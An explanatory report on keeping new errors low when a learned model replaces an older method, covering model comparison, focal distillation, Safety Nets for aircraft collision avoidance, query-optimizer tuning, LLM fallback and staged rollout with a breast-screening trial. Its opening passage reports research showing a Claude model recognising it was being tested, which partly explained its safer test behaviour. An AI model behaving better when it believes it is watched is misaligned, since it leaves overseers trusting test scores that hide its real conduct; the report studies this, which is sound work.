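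To check, the researchers weakened these features and other directions connected with fiction or testing. The unaltered model took no harmful action in 100 scenarios. When some of the directions were weakened, it did so in as many as 8 or 9 percent, while weakening ten random features produced no harmful actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took such actions in about 11 percent. In scenarios about financial crime, weakening the directions made no difference. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models, which an operator who had seen only the test scores would have had no reason to suspect.

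Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 4 with its replacement by exaggerating the differences between them. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers replaced the new model's score with

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

Raising α makes rare changes more common and so easier to notice. The amplified model remarked more often that it was being tested. It was also blunter, sometimes opening with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks the bluntness came from training the model to flatter users less, and that too much of this training might make a model rude.

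No feature related to deception or secrecy changed noticeably in strength, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule deception out. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5, storytelling features had strengthened on several of the tests for harmful behaviour, but the company said the significance of such trends was unclear.

### From a difference to an error

A crosscoder needs the activations of both models. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't get them and has to rely on the developer or compare outputs. If the old method was a rule set, a formula or a person, it has no activations. Comparing outputs should still work for text, since it needs only two answers to the same input. The clinic could give a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a typist and one from the speech recogniser. The model might well report that the recogniser writes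 full sentences where the typists left gaps.

A comparison that finds no differences is weak evidence that nothing changed. Most of the successful comparisons found changes that researchers had planted, and a planted change is usually a single, consistent habit, while a real update may change hundreds of things slightly. Nobody outside the developers, and perhaps nobody at all, has a full list of what changed between the versions of Gemini and Claude that were compared, so nobody can calculate how much the comparisons missed. Kempf and colleagues say that their measures can't detect missed differences and that their methods aren't ready to serve alone as a safety audit.

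Even a real difference may not be an error. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, and a new behavior may correct an old fault. A publisher may welcome a model that refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, while a library that wants help with quotations may not. Someone who knows the work has to decide whether a difference is an error, much as experts do when they review cases where two methods disagree.

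A finding can greatly reduce the work of that review. Suppose the office finds the copyright feature and learns that it is active on 1 percent of requests. Staff would have to go through about 30,000 randomly sampled requests to see 300 of this kind. If they can record the new model's activations, a program can pick out 300 directly, run both models on them and pass on those where the answers differ. An expert then marks which answers are right, and the office learns how many of these requests the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong.

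## Limiting new errors by training and by fallback

When a new model gets cases wrong that the old method got right, its developers can retrain it to make fewer of these errors. The operator can also keep the old method for some cases, which is called fallback. Retraining has cut these errors by more than half in some tests but has not eliminated them. Fallback can eliminate them, but only under conditions that most learned models don't meet.

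### A penalty on new errors

Ordinary training ignores which examples the old method got right. Bansal and colleagues change this by adding a term to the loss. Write L for the ordinary loss on one training example, which is large when the new model gives the right answer a low probability. Their loss is

- L + λ × L if the old model was right on the example
- L if the old model was wrong.

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 2, a mistake on an example the old method got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on any other example. The calculation requires only a record of which training examples the old method got right, so it should work just as well when the old method is a set of rules or a clerk.

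Bansal and colleagues tried the penalty on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. Raising λ made the new model keep more of the old model's correct predictions. At first performance barely fell, but raising λ further made the new model clearly worse at its task. They also trained the new model to match the old model's probabilities, either on every example or only on those the old model got right. Both methods did worse than the plain penalty, because the old model had been trained on only 200 examples and the new model reproduced its unreliable probabilities.

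### Imitating the old model where it was right

Yan and colleagues got better results from imitation. Their method, focal distillation, compares the raw scores that the two networks give to every possible class of picture. Call half the squared distance between the two sets of scores D. If the old network scores a picture 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the new one scores it 4 for each, D is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. The loss is

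L + (α + β) × D if the old network was right, and L + α × D if it was wrong.

The best setting Yan and colleagues tried, α = 1 and β = 5, trains the new network to copy the old one on every example, including its mistakes, but gives six times as much weight to the examples the old one got right. When they set α to 0 and β to 1, so that the new network copied only the successes, 5.25 percent of test images were still negative flips, compared with 3.90 percent when it copied everything equally. They concluded that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can keep the successes.

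They also tested a penalty of the same form as Bansal and colleagues', with λ = 1. The table gives the new network's error rate followed by its negative flip rate, both as percentages of the test images. ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and iNaturalist is a similar collection of plants and animals.

| Update | Ordinary training | Penalty on new errors | Focal distillation |
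|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ImageNet | 30.29 / 6.44 | 29.34 / 5.72 | 30.47 / 2.35 |
| Same design, iNaturalist | 41.06 / 7.77 | 45.47 / 11.07 | 41.78 / 2.71 |
| Larger network, ImageNet | 25.85 / 4.89 | 24.41 / 3.78 | 26.53 / 2.92 |
| Twice as many classes, ImageNet | 23.65 / 8.05 | 23.74 / 7.70 | 25.11 / 7.37 |

On ImageNet, when the old and new networks had the same design, focal distillation cut the flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose by less than 0.2 points. The new network also corrected fewer of the old one's errors. The share of images it corrected, which equals the flip rate plus the gain in accuracy, fell from 6.39 to 2.12 percent. This matters little here because the new network was no more accurate than the old one even without focal distillation.

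The trade-off between preventing new errors and correcting old ones matters more when the new network is better. In the update to a larger network, ordinary training corrected old errors on 9.28 percent of the images and introduced new errors on 4.89 percent. With focal distillation, these figures were 6.63 percent and 2.92 percent. Focal distillation therefore reduced new errors by 1.97 percentage points but also reduced corrections by 2.65 points, which is worthwhile only if a new error is at least 1.35 times as harmful as an old one.

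For the larger network, the simple penalty reduced both the errors and the flips, although Yan and colleagues dismiss it as ineffective. An operator would prefer it to focal distillation for that network unless a new error did about 3.5 times as much harm as an old one. But on iNaturalist, the same penalty made both errors and flips much worse. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a λ that protects the old successes without making the network memorise them. A developer can try both methods easily enough, but should not assume that either will help.

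The two groups probably reached opposite findings on imitation because their old models differed in quality. A new model loses more accuracy when it imitates a weaker old one. Yan and colleagues' old network was about as accurate as the new network trained without imitation, so its scores were worth copying. In another test, they replaced a small network trained on half the data with a larger one trained on all of it. Focal distillation then lowered the flip rate only from 3.56 to 2.44 percent, and the error rate rose from 23.81 to 27.90 percent.

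Focal distillation also needs the old model's score for every possible answer. A typist or a written rule gives an answer without scores, so an operator replacing either one would have to use the penalty or something like it.

### Averaging many networks

Yan and colleagues got their lowest flip rate on the ImageNet test, 1.70 percent, with ensembles that each averaged the outputs of 16 networks trained from different random starts. Many of the flips between two networks come from their different starts, and averaging removes some of them. As the researchers added networks, the error rate soon stopped falling, but the flip rate continued to fall.

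This result required an ensemble both before and after the update, so it doesn't help an operator whose old method is a single network or a set of rules. It could help a developer who expects to update a model many times and has enough computing power to start with an ensemble. But an ensemble of 16 takes about 16 times as much computing for every answer, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical in large systems. The two ensembles were also more accurate than the single networks, with error rates near 26 percent, so they had fewer errors that could count as flips. The relative flip rate, which adjusts for this, was 8.9 percent for the ensembles and 11.1 percent for focal distillation, so averaging still did better, though by less than the raw figures suggest.

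Ricci and colleagues' margin-preserving training aims to keep the old model's margins as the new one learns, so that the old model's correct answers are harder to overturn. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of its nearest rival. If the old model scored the right answer 9 and the next one 3, its scores can shift a good deal before the answer changes, whereas with scores of 9 and 8.5 a slight shift is enough.

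### Why some flips remain

All these training methods penalize new errors but don't rule them out. Training will still introduce a new error if avoiding it would raise the loss more elsewhere. Yan and colleagues found flips even among the images the network trained on, at a higher rate than on the test images. Increasing the weight β doesn't solve the problem. When they raised it from 10 to 20, the error rate rose to 33.55 percent and the flip rate to 6.94 percent, which is worse than with ordinary training.

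The extra loss terms also apply only to training examples. The old network's behaviour on those examples is usually some guide to similar new cases, but the loss doesn't guarantee that the new network will treat the new cases in the same way. Focal distillation removed flips at about the same rate whether the networks were uncertain or confident, so low confidence doesn't clearly identify the remaining flips.

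A flip rate of 2.35 percent means 23,500 lost cases in every million. That may be good enough for a photo collection. An operator who can't accept any lost cases needs something outside the model to catch them.

### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

Aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. Its planned successor, ACAS X, uses tables that score each possible piece of advice in each situation, and it gives the advice with the highest score. Engineers calculated the scores using a mathematical model of how encounters develop. The tables are too big for the aircraft's computers. One for drones, reduced by a factor of about 180, would still need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

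In this task the old method is also the specification, so any advice that differs from the table counts as an error. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use this to build a system that makes no such errors at the points in the table. They worked with two simplified, openly available versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of each table and, wherever a network's advice was wrong, stored the table's advice in a separate, smaller table. In flight, the system would round the measured situation to the nearest point and use the stored advice for that point if there was any, and the network's advice otherwise.

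| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems agree with their tables at every point. A worse network only makes the system larger, because it needs more corrections. Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on all the points and held none back for testing. That would usually be a serious mistake, but here the developers have checked every point the networks will have to handle.

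This makes certification much simpler. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that a learned model behaves correctly in all the conditions it is meant for. Testing a sample can't provide that, and the theoretical statistical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every point meets several of the agency's objectives directly. The finished systems also answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, which is fast enough because the aircraft needs new advice about once a second.

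The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but that figure is for a much fuller version. Their turning system, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain table storing only the best advice for each point, at one byte per point, would give exactly the same answers as the Safety Nets in less space, about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better storage format would shrink the larger system to about 20 MiB. They also warn that a full-scale system would be considerably larger than the ones they built. A Safety Net may well save memory at full scale, but these tests don't establish that.

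### What the guarantee leaves out

The Safety Net guarantee holds at the points in the table, but real aircraft are nearly always between them. The original system interpolates, blending the scores from the surrounding points. The Safety Net rounds to the nearest point, which can produce different advice.

Suppose an encounter lies 40 percent of the way from point A to point B, with these invented scores:

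| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Score at A | 10 | 9 |
| Score at B | 2 | 12 |
| Blended score (60% A, 40% B) | 6.8 | 10.2 |

The original system advises a right turn, but the Safety Net rounds to A and advises a left turn. If the original advice was correct, the replacement makes a new error even though it matches the old table at every point. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave the spaces between the points to future work. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers covered those spaces by using mathematical proof to check 304,000 whole regions, but only for a single value of the time to closest approach and for fixed speeds.

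The table itself may also be wrong. If the engineers misjudged how quickly pilots react when they modeled encounters, some of the table's advice will be bad, and the Safety Net will reproduce it. By design, the system has no negative flips at the checked points, but it also has no positive flips there. This suits an operator who only wants to fit the old method into a smaller computer, but it doesn't help one who wants a more accurate method.

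### Proving selected properties

Another approach is to prove that a network can never do certain things. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for this and applies it to 45 early prototype networks for the drone version of ACAS X. The paper reports proofs, for example, that a network always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, including those between the points of a table.

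The method relies on the networks being built from simple parts. Each internal node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once we know which nodes are passing on a positive value, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. The program then tries to find an input that breaks the property, which would give the engineers an example of the fault, or to prove that no such input exists.

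A toy network with two nodes shows how this works. One node calculates max(0, x), the other calculates max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 5 when x is between −3 and 4. If x is zero or positive, the second node gives 0, so the output is x, which is at most 4. If x is negative, the first node gives 0, so the output is −x, which is at most 3. These two cases cover every input in the range, so we have proved the property without testing individual values.

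Two nodes can be active or inactive in at most four combinations, but the 300 nodes in each prototype network can have up to 2^300. Katz and colleagues avoid trying them all by letting the program temporarily break the rules for some nodes and fix the violations as it searches. It splits the problem into separate cases only when it has to. This works much better in practice than the worst case would suggest. But the problem is inherently hard, and Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

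A proof also covers only the properties someone wrote down. A network might always give the all-clear at long range and still turn the wrong way in thousands of closer encounters where the table was right. Reluplex is therefore most useful to an operator worried about new errors when the errors that matter most are few and easy to describe. It doesn't need an old method for comparison, so it can also show that a network avoids an error the old method made.

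### Changing one rule at a time

In one example, from databases, a learned model adjusts the old method rather than replacing it. A query states what data someone wants, such as last month's sales to customers in Lyon, but not how to find it. The database could look up the customers first or the sales first. Both plans give the same answer, but one may take a thousand times longer. A program called the query optimizer chooses the plan, using written rules and an estimate of how long each plan would take. A new error here would slow the query but not change its answer.

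In *Query Optimization in the Wild*, Tian (2025) writes that companies hesitate to replace this program with a learned one because engineers have to explain and repair slow queries, and because a model trained on past queries may do badly when the queries change. Tian, who works at Microsoft, compares full replacement to a "heart transplant" and recommends the "pacemaker approach", in which a model improves the settings of the existing optimizer.

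*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, a tool they built for SCOPE, a Microsoft system that runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules, and switching some of them on or off can produce a better plan for a particular job. An earlier version of the project tried many random combinations of changes. Some made jobs much faster, but others doubled the resources a job used, and when several rules had changed at once, engineers could hardly tell which one had caused the problem.

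QO-Advisor therefore changes at most one rule for each job. More than 60 percent of SCOPE jobs recur with the same structure, so the system can work out a change after one run and apply it to later ones. Each day it goes through the following steps:

1. A program finds the rules that could affect a job's plan, about ten on average.
2. A learned model picks one rule to switch on or off, or leaves the job alone.
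3. The old optimizer estimates the cost of the new plan, and the system drops the change if the estimate hasn't fallen.
4. The system runs a sample of the remaining jobs with and without the change, away from live work.
5. A second model uses the trial results to predict the change in processor and data-transfer time. The system accepts the change only if it predicts a saving of at least 10 percent.

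If an accepted change turns out badly, engineers can return the job to its old plan by undoing a single setting. Other databases do something similar when a plan gets slower. Tian reports that Microsoft's SQL Server can return to the last plan known to work well, and that Oracle's database keeps a set of approved plans for each query.

The trial runs are necessary because the old optimizer's estimates are unreliable. In a test of 950 jobs, more than 40 percent of those with large estimated savings ran slower. But the estimates screen out the worst plans. When the engineers ignored them and changed rules at random, some plans were so slow that the trial runs, which normally take less than half a day, had not finished after three days.

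A single successful trial isn't enough either, because jobs on such a large system vary a lot from run to run. When the engineers ran unchanged jobs ten times each, more than 90 percent varied in running time by over 5 percent. Among jobs that a change had made faster one week, more than 40 percent were slower with the same change a week later. To deal with this, the second model uses the amount of data a job reads and writes, which is steadier than its running time. In a test on 150 jobs, 91 percent of those it predicted would save at least 10 percent did save something. The other 9 percent presumably used as much as before or more.

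The published results for QO-Advisor come from 70 jobs in one production workload. Engineers reran these jobs in a test environment before release. Total processor and data-transfer time fell by 14.3 percent, and total running time fell by 8.9 percent. More than 80 percent of the jobs used less processor and data-transfer time, and the worst used 15 percent more. About 20 percent ran longer, the worst by roughly 45 percent. The engineers had tuned the system to save resources, so it controls running time less tightly. Based on these results, Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for that workload in November 2021.

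Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft expect only about 5 percent of distinct jobs to receive a change. If a fifth of those run longer, about 1 percent of all jobs get slower. They also warn that regressions in even 1 percent of jobs could overwhelm the support team. Some of the slowdowns are probably ordinary variation, though, and users are unlikely to complain about a job that takes 3 percent longer. QO-Advisor reduces the number and size of new errors and makes each one easy to undo. It can still introduce some, but unlike a Safety Net, it can also do better than the old method.

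### Sending risky cases to the old model

An operator who has updated a language model could keep the old version and send it the requests the new one is most likely to get wrong. This requires a signal that identifies those requests before anyone knows the right answer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested several such signals on five version updates of openly available models.

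The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two models, for instance by measuring how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model does. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Comparing the models helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, where a fluent program that the model assigns high probability can still fail its tests. Even on these harder tasks, the best signal varied from one update to the next, and combining several rarely improved on the best one alone.

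The signals work much better when the comparison includes only questions that the old model got right. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new model was less confident on a randomly chosen question it got wrong than on one it got right in 82 to 85 percent of such comparisons. Across all questions, the figure for picking out the new errors fell to 59 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. The new model is also unsure about many questions that the old model got wrong, and sending those to the old model would achieve nothing. In live use, it isn't known which questions the old model would get right.

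Looking for disagreement between the two models doesn't solve this, because disagreement can mean either a lost case or a corrected one, and its size doesn't show which model is right. On the same questions, a measure of the difference between the models' probabilities picked out lost cases almost perfectly among those the old model had answered correctly, scoring 94 to 100 percent. Over all questions, it scored only 67 to 77 percent.

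The researchers then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10 percent of requests to the old model. The counts below follow from the percentages they report for three examples.

| Update and task | Lost cases repaired | Corrected cases given up | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points |
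| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma example shows a clear gain, and it amounts to three problems out of 164. A split of five to two could easily be chance, as with the plant's small sample of alarms. The researchers also chose the signal for each example after seeing which one worked, whereas an operator would have to choose it beforehand on separate data. The obvious choice, the new model's confidence, would have repaired none of the lost cases for Gemma and 18 for Qwen, which is more than the signal in the table repaired.

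The accuracy figures, however, count all errors equally. If a new error does more harm than an old one, the Llama fallback is worthwhile despite leaving accuracy unchanged. The Qwen fallback is worthwhile if a new error does more than about 1.33 times as much harm as an old one. So a fallback that doesn't raise accuracy may still suit an operator whose users have built their work around the old model's successes. But in each of the three examples, the fallback repaired less than a third of the lost cases.

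### When a guarantee is possible

The Safety Net rules out lost cases at the checked points because the task has several unusual features. Everyone accepts the old table's advice as correct, and there are few enough points for a computer to check them all. The network is fixed after training and always gives the same answer to the same input. The system also maps every live situation to one the engineers have already checked.

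The clinic's speech recogniser has almost none of these features. Nobody could list every possible recording, and the typists can't supply the correct transcript for each one in advance. The alarm rules at the chemical plant come closer, since a computer can run them on any alarm, but they are wrong on a tenth of the alarms. If the engineers stored every case where the model differed from the rules and always used the rules' answer in those cases, they would prevent the 200 new errors but bring back the 500 old ones that the model had corrected.

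The plant can still guarantee that it will never dismiss a real fault that the rules alone would have passed on. To do this, it sends an alarm to the control room whenever either the rules or the model would. The guarantee holds whatever the model does, even for alarms nobody has tested, and it doesn't depend on understanding the model. This approach works for the plant because dismissing a real fault is much worse than passing on a false alarm.

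On the 10,000 test alarms, the combination would have these results:

| | Missed faults, compared with the rules | False calls, compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 more | 310 fewer |
| Either method can raise the alarm | 10 fewer | 180 more |

The combination makes 1,170 errors, more than the rules (1,000) or the model (700), but it misses the fewest faults. Compared with the model alone, it catches 20 more faults but adds 490 needless inspections, or about 25 for each extra fault caught. Operators worried about gas leaks would probably be glad to make that trade. At a plant where staff already ignore half the alarms, the extra false calls might make things worse.

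Limiting how far a learned model may depart from a formula also gives a guarantee that holds for every possible input but is weaker than "no new errors". In each design, the operator must choose which errors to rule out and accept more of another kind in return.

### What it costs to keep the old method

With fallback, the operator can't simply switch off the old method. The resources this takes depend on how often the old method has to run. The Safety Net needs the full table only while engineers are building the system, and the aircraft carries only the corrections. QO-Advisor keeps the old optimizer running for every job, but Microsoft would do that anyway. The main extra work is the trial runs, which QO-Advisor limits to a fixed budget.

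Routing between two language models costs more. If requests are routed by the new model's confidence, the old model runs only on those sent back to it, but it must always be ready. If they are routed by comparing the two models, both must process every request. Both methods also use the models' internal probabilities, which a supplier may not reveal. An operator who rents a model may lose the old version when the supplier withdraws it.

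An old method is hardest to keep as a fallback when it depends on people. If the clinic sends one recording in ten to a typist, it needs far fewer typists, and those who stay get mostly the mumbled and noisy recordings. They may lose speed or leave. The clinic's figures for the typists' performance date from when they typed everything, so after a year or two it would need to test them again before relying on them as the safe choice.

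An old method kept as a fallback also needs maintenance. Someone has to add new equipment to the plant's rules and new drug names to the typists' reference list, even though the learned model does most of the work. Otherwise the old method gradually gets worse at the cases it is there to catch, and the operator may not notice because it now handles so few cases.

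## Putting the model into use and watching it

An operator who has tested a model and limited its likely errors still has to decide how quickly to hand over the work. Live cases differ from collected ones, and a test set can't show how staff will react to the model's answers. Operators therefore often introduce the model in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody.

| Stage | What to record | What should stop it | What stays hidden |
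|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Both methods' outputs on every case, their versions and settings, and the outcome | A listed severe error, or more lost cases than the limit allows | How staff will use the output, and outcomes nobody follows up |
| Small share of live cases | Also which method decided each case, and what staff did with the output | A severe error, or an error count above a preset threshold | Rare errors and slow harm |
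| Controlled trial | Who was in which group, and what happened to everyone | Clear signs of harm at a planned check | Which people the other method would have served better |
| Full use | Versions, staff corrections, and results of random audits | A rise in audited errors, or an untested change by the supplier | Errors in cases nobody checks |
| Withdrawal | Which decisions the model made, and why it is going | An old method that no longer works well enough to take over | Harm that nobody traces back to the model |

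The operator should set the limits before each stage begins and name someone who may stop the stage without asking permission, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to overlook one bad week.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model processes live cases while the old method still makes the decisions. The clinic's typists would keep writing the letters, and the speech recogniser would transcribe the same recordings in the background. This exposes the model to cases that the clinic never collected, but only if engineers feed it the recordings before the typists discard any. If it gets only the typists' finished files, it will never receive the recording of an empty room that a typist would have thrown away.

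Shadow running gives the operator both the old method's answer and the model's answer for every case, but often not the correct answer. At the chemical plant, someone inspects the equipment only if the rules send the alarm to the control room.

| | Model would send the alarm | Model would dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules send it** | An inspection shows whether both were right. | An inspection shows whether the model would have missed a fault. |
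| **Rules dismiss it** | Nobody inspects. The model may have caught a fault or made a new false call. | Nobody inspects. A fault that both methods miss stays hidden. |

The plant will therefore learn about real faults that the rules flagged but the model would have dismissed, which are the new errors of most concern. It won't learn how many new false alarms the model would send unless it also inspects some of the alarms that only the model would send.

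A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD did something similar with breast screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI system's results. If the system's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint review even if no radiologist had flagged it. The system could add cases to the review but not remove them. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the system found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. These totals don't show how many of the 250 the new pairing would have missed, but the researchers could count them because both methods had judged the same images. A cancer that neither method flagged would be found only later.

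Shadow running can also make a dangerous model look good when the old method's decisions affect the outcome. Suppose a hospital shadow-runs the pneumonia model that treats asthma as a good sign. The model rates an asthma patient as low risk, the doctors send him to intensive care as usual, and he survives. The model's prediction then counts as correct, although he may have survived only because the doctors did not act on it.

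The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering shadow running as evidence for medical devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA describes evidence ranging from tests on past patient data, through shadow running, to a prospective study if the risk warrants one. The FDA's paper invites comments and sets no rules.

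### A small share of live cases

Next, the operator lets the model decide a few cases, and staff act on its answers for the first time. Choosing these cases at random gives the fairest comparison with the old method. If a clinic starts with quiet consulting rooms because they are easy, it will not learn how the model performs on the wards.

For ordinary errors, the operator needs a threshold that the error count will seldom cross by chance. In the clinic's test, the model made an error in 5 percent of transcripts. If that rate holds, a batch of 400 live transcripts should contain about 20 with errors. If the clinic stops using the model when a batch contains 30 or more, it has about a 2 percent chance of stopping needlessly when the error rate is unchanged, and about a 96 percent chance of stopping when the rate has doubled. Checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm. If each weekly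 check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one.

A small release limits the harm from rare errors, but it also delays their discovery. Suppose the clinic makes 10,000 recordings a month and gives the model 1 percent of them. A model that invents a drug in one recording out of 20,000 would make that error about once in 17 years, compared with once every two months in full use. The first invented drug would therefore probably appear after the full release.

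### A controlled trial of AI in breast screening

An operator can undo a bad update to a photo collection. When errors can do lasting harm, as a missed cancer can, researchers randomly assign people to the old or the new method and compare their outcomes.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could take over some of the reading of screening mammograms without causing more missed cancers. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and those scoring 1 to 9 went to one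 radiologist while those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial does not support screening without radiologists.

Early results covered 80,033 of the women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.1 without it, and the system cut the reading work by 44 percent. But these counts don't include the cancers that radiologists missed. To estimate how many they missed, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of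 a woman's last screening.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that such trials suit a new treatment that may have some advantage other than being more effective. Here the advantage is less work. The researchers choose a margin beforehand, which *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* defines as the largest loss that would still be clinically acceptable. MASAI's margin was 20 percent, so the AI-supported method would pass if

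upper end of the 95 percent range for (interval cancer rate with AI / rate without AI) < 1.20.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of the known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. Because the range extends above 1, the true effect could be no change or even an 18 percent rise in interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline says that AI cut them by 12 percent. The rise in sensitivity is better supported, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3 percent of the time.

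Whether a model counts as non-inferior depends on the margin. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 mammograms, used a margin of 10 percent for its own measures. With that margin, MASAI would not have shown non-inferiority, because 1.18 is more than 1.10. Choosing the margin is a judgment that no calculation can settle. At the control group's rate, a 20 percent increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women, and someone has to decide whether the saving in radiologists' time justifies that risk. For drugs, one method that FDA recommends starts from a cautious estimate of the old treatment's benefit over a placebo. The new treatment then has to keep part of that benefit, typically at least half.

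People often misread these trials, or skip them. In a review of 88 studies published from 1992 to 1996, cited in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, 67 percent claimed that two treatments were equivalent because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. A small enough study will nearly always find no significant difference. People also take "non-inferior" to mean "no worse". If a very large trial gave a range of 1.05 to 1.15, the new method would be worse but would still pass with a margin of 20 percent. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes this possibility.

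### What the average leaves open about one missed cancer

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Each woman had only one kind of screening, so nobody can say how many of those 82 cancers two radiologists would have caught. The number could be 5 or 40. The trial measured the difference between the number of errors corrected and the number introduced, but not either number itself. A woman whose cancer was missed after a single reading can't learn from the trial whether a second reader would have seen it.

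Some interval cancers grow quickly after a clear mammogram, so not every one is a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who had interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 of them, or 31 percent. If the same share held in MASAI's control group, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers were visible beforehand. The margin allowed up to about 19 more interval cancers. If all 19 had been visible, the number of avoidable misses could have risen by nearly two thirds while the total stayed within the margin. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but a margin on the total gives weak protection against it.

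The AI system can also direct a radiologist's attention to the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers in a type of 3D screening. An AI model had marked the true site of the cancer in 16 of them and a wrong site in 11. A high score in one of those 11 cases would have correctly flagged the woman, but a radiologist who checked only the marked spot might well have cleared her.

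The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and adding interval cancers brings the totals to about 420 and 355. Because the groups were randomly assigned, they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but some cancers of the kind AI helped to find probably remained undiagnosed in the control group two years later. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. The interval cancer rate can't distinguish these possibilities.

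Gommers and colleagues also found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

### Full use and the errors nobody hears about

After the full release, the model handles more cases than in all the earlier stages combined, but the operator may know less about each one. Unless the old method still runs on some cases, nobody can count the ones it would have gotten right and the model gets wrong. People also tend to check the model's output only when it calls for action.

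When the plant's model sends a technician to a healthy pump, the technician complains. When it wrongly filters out an alarm about a real fault, nobody checks the pump, which may fail months later without anyone connecting the failure to the alarm. Similarly, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Engineers who adjust a model in response to complaints will therefore tend to reduce the errors that people notice and may increase the ones that go unnoticed.

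The best remedy is to check a random sample of the cases in which the model recommended doing nothing. Then

estimated missed faults = alarms dismissed × faults found in the sample / sample size.

Suppose the model dismisses 80,000 alarms a year. Technicians inspect a random 800 of them and find 2 real faults. The estimate is 200 missed faults a year, but with so few found, the true number could be from about 25 to 720. The plant can narrow this range by inspecting more of the alarms that would be dangerous to miss. It can also easily run the old rules on the 800 alarms to see whether they would have caught the two faults.

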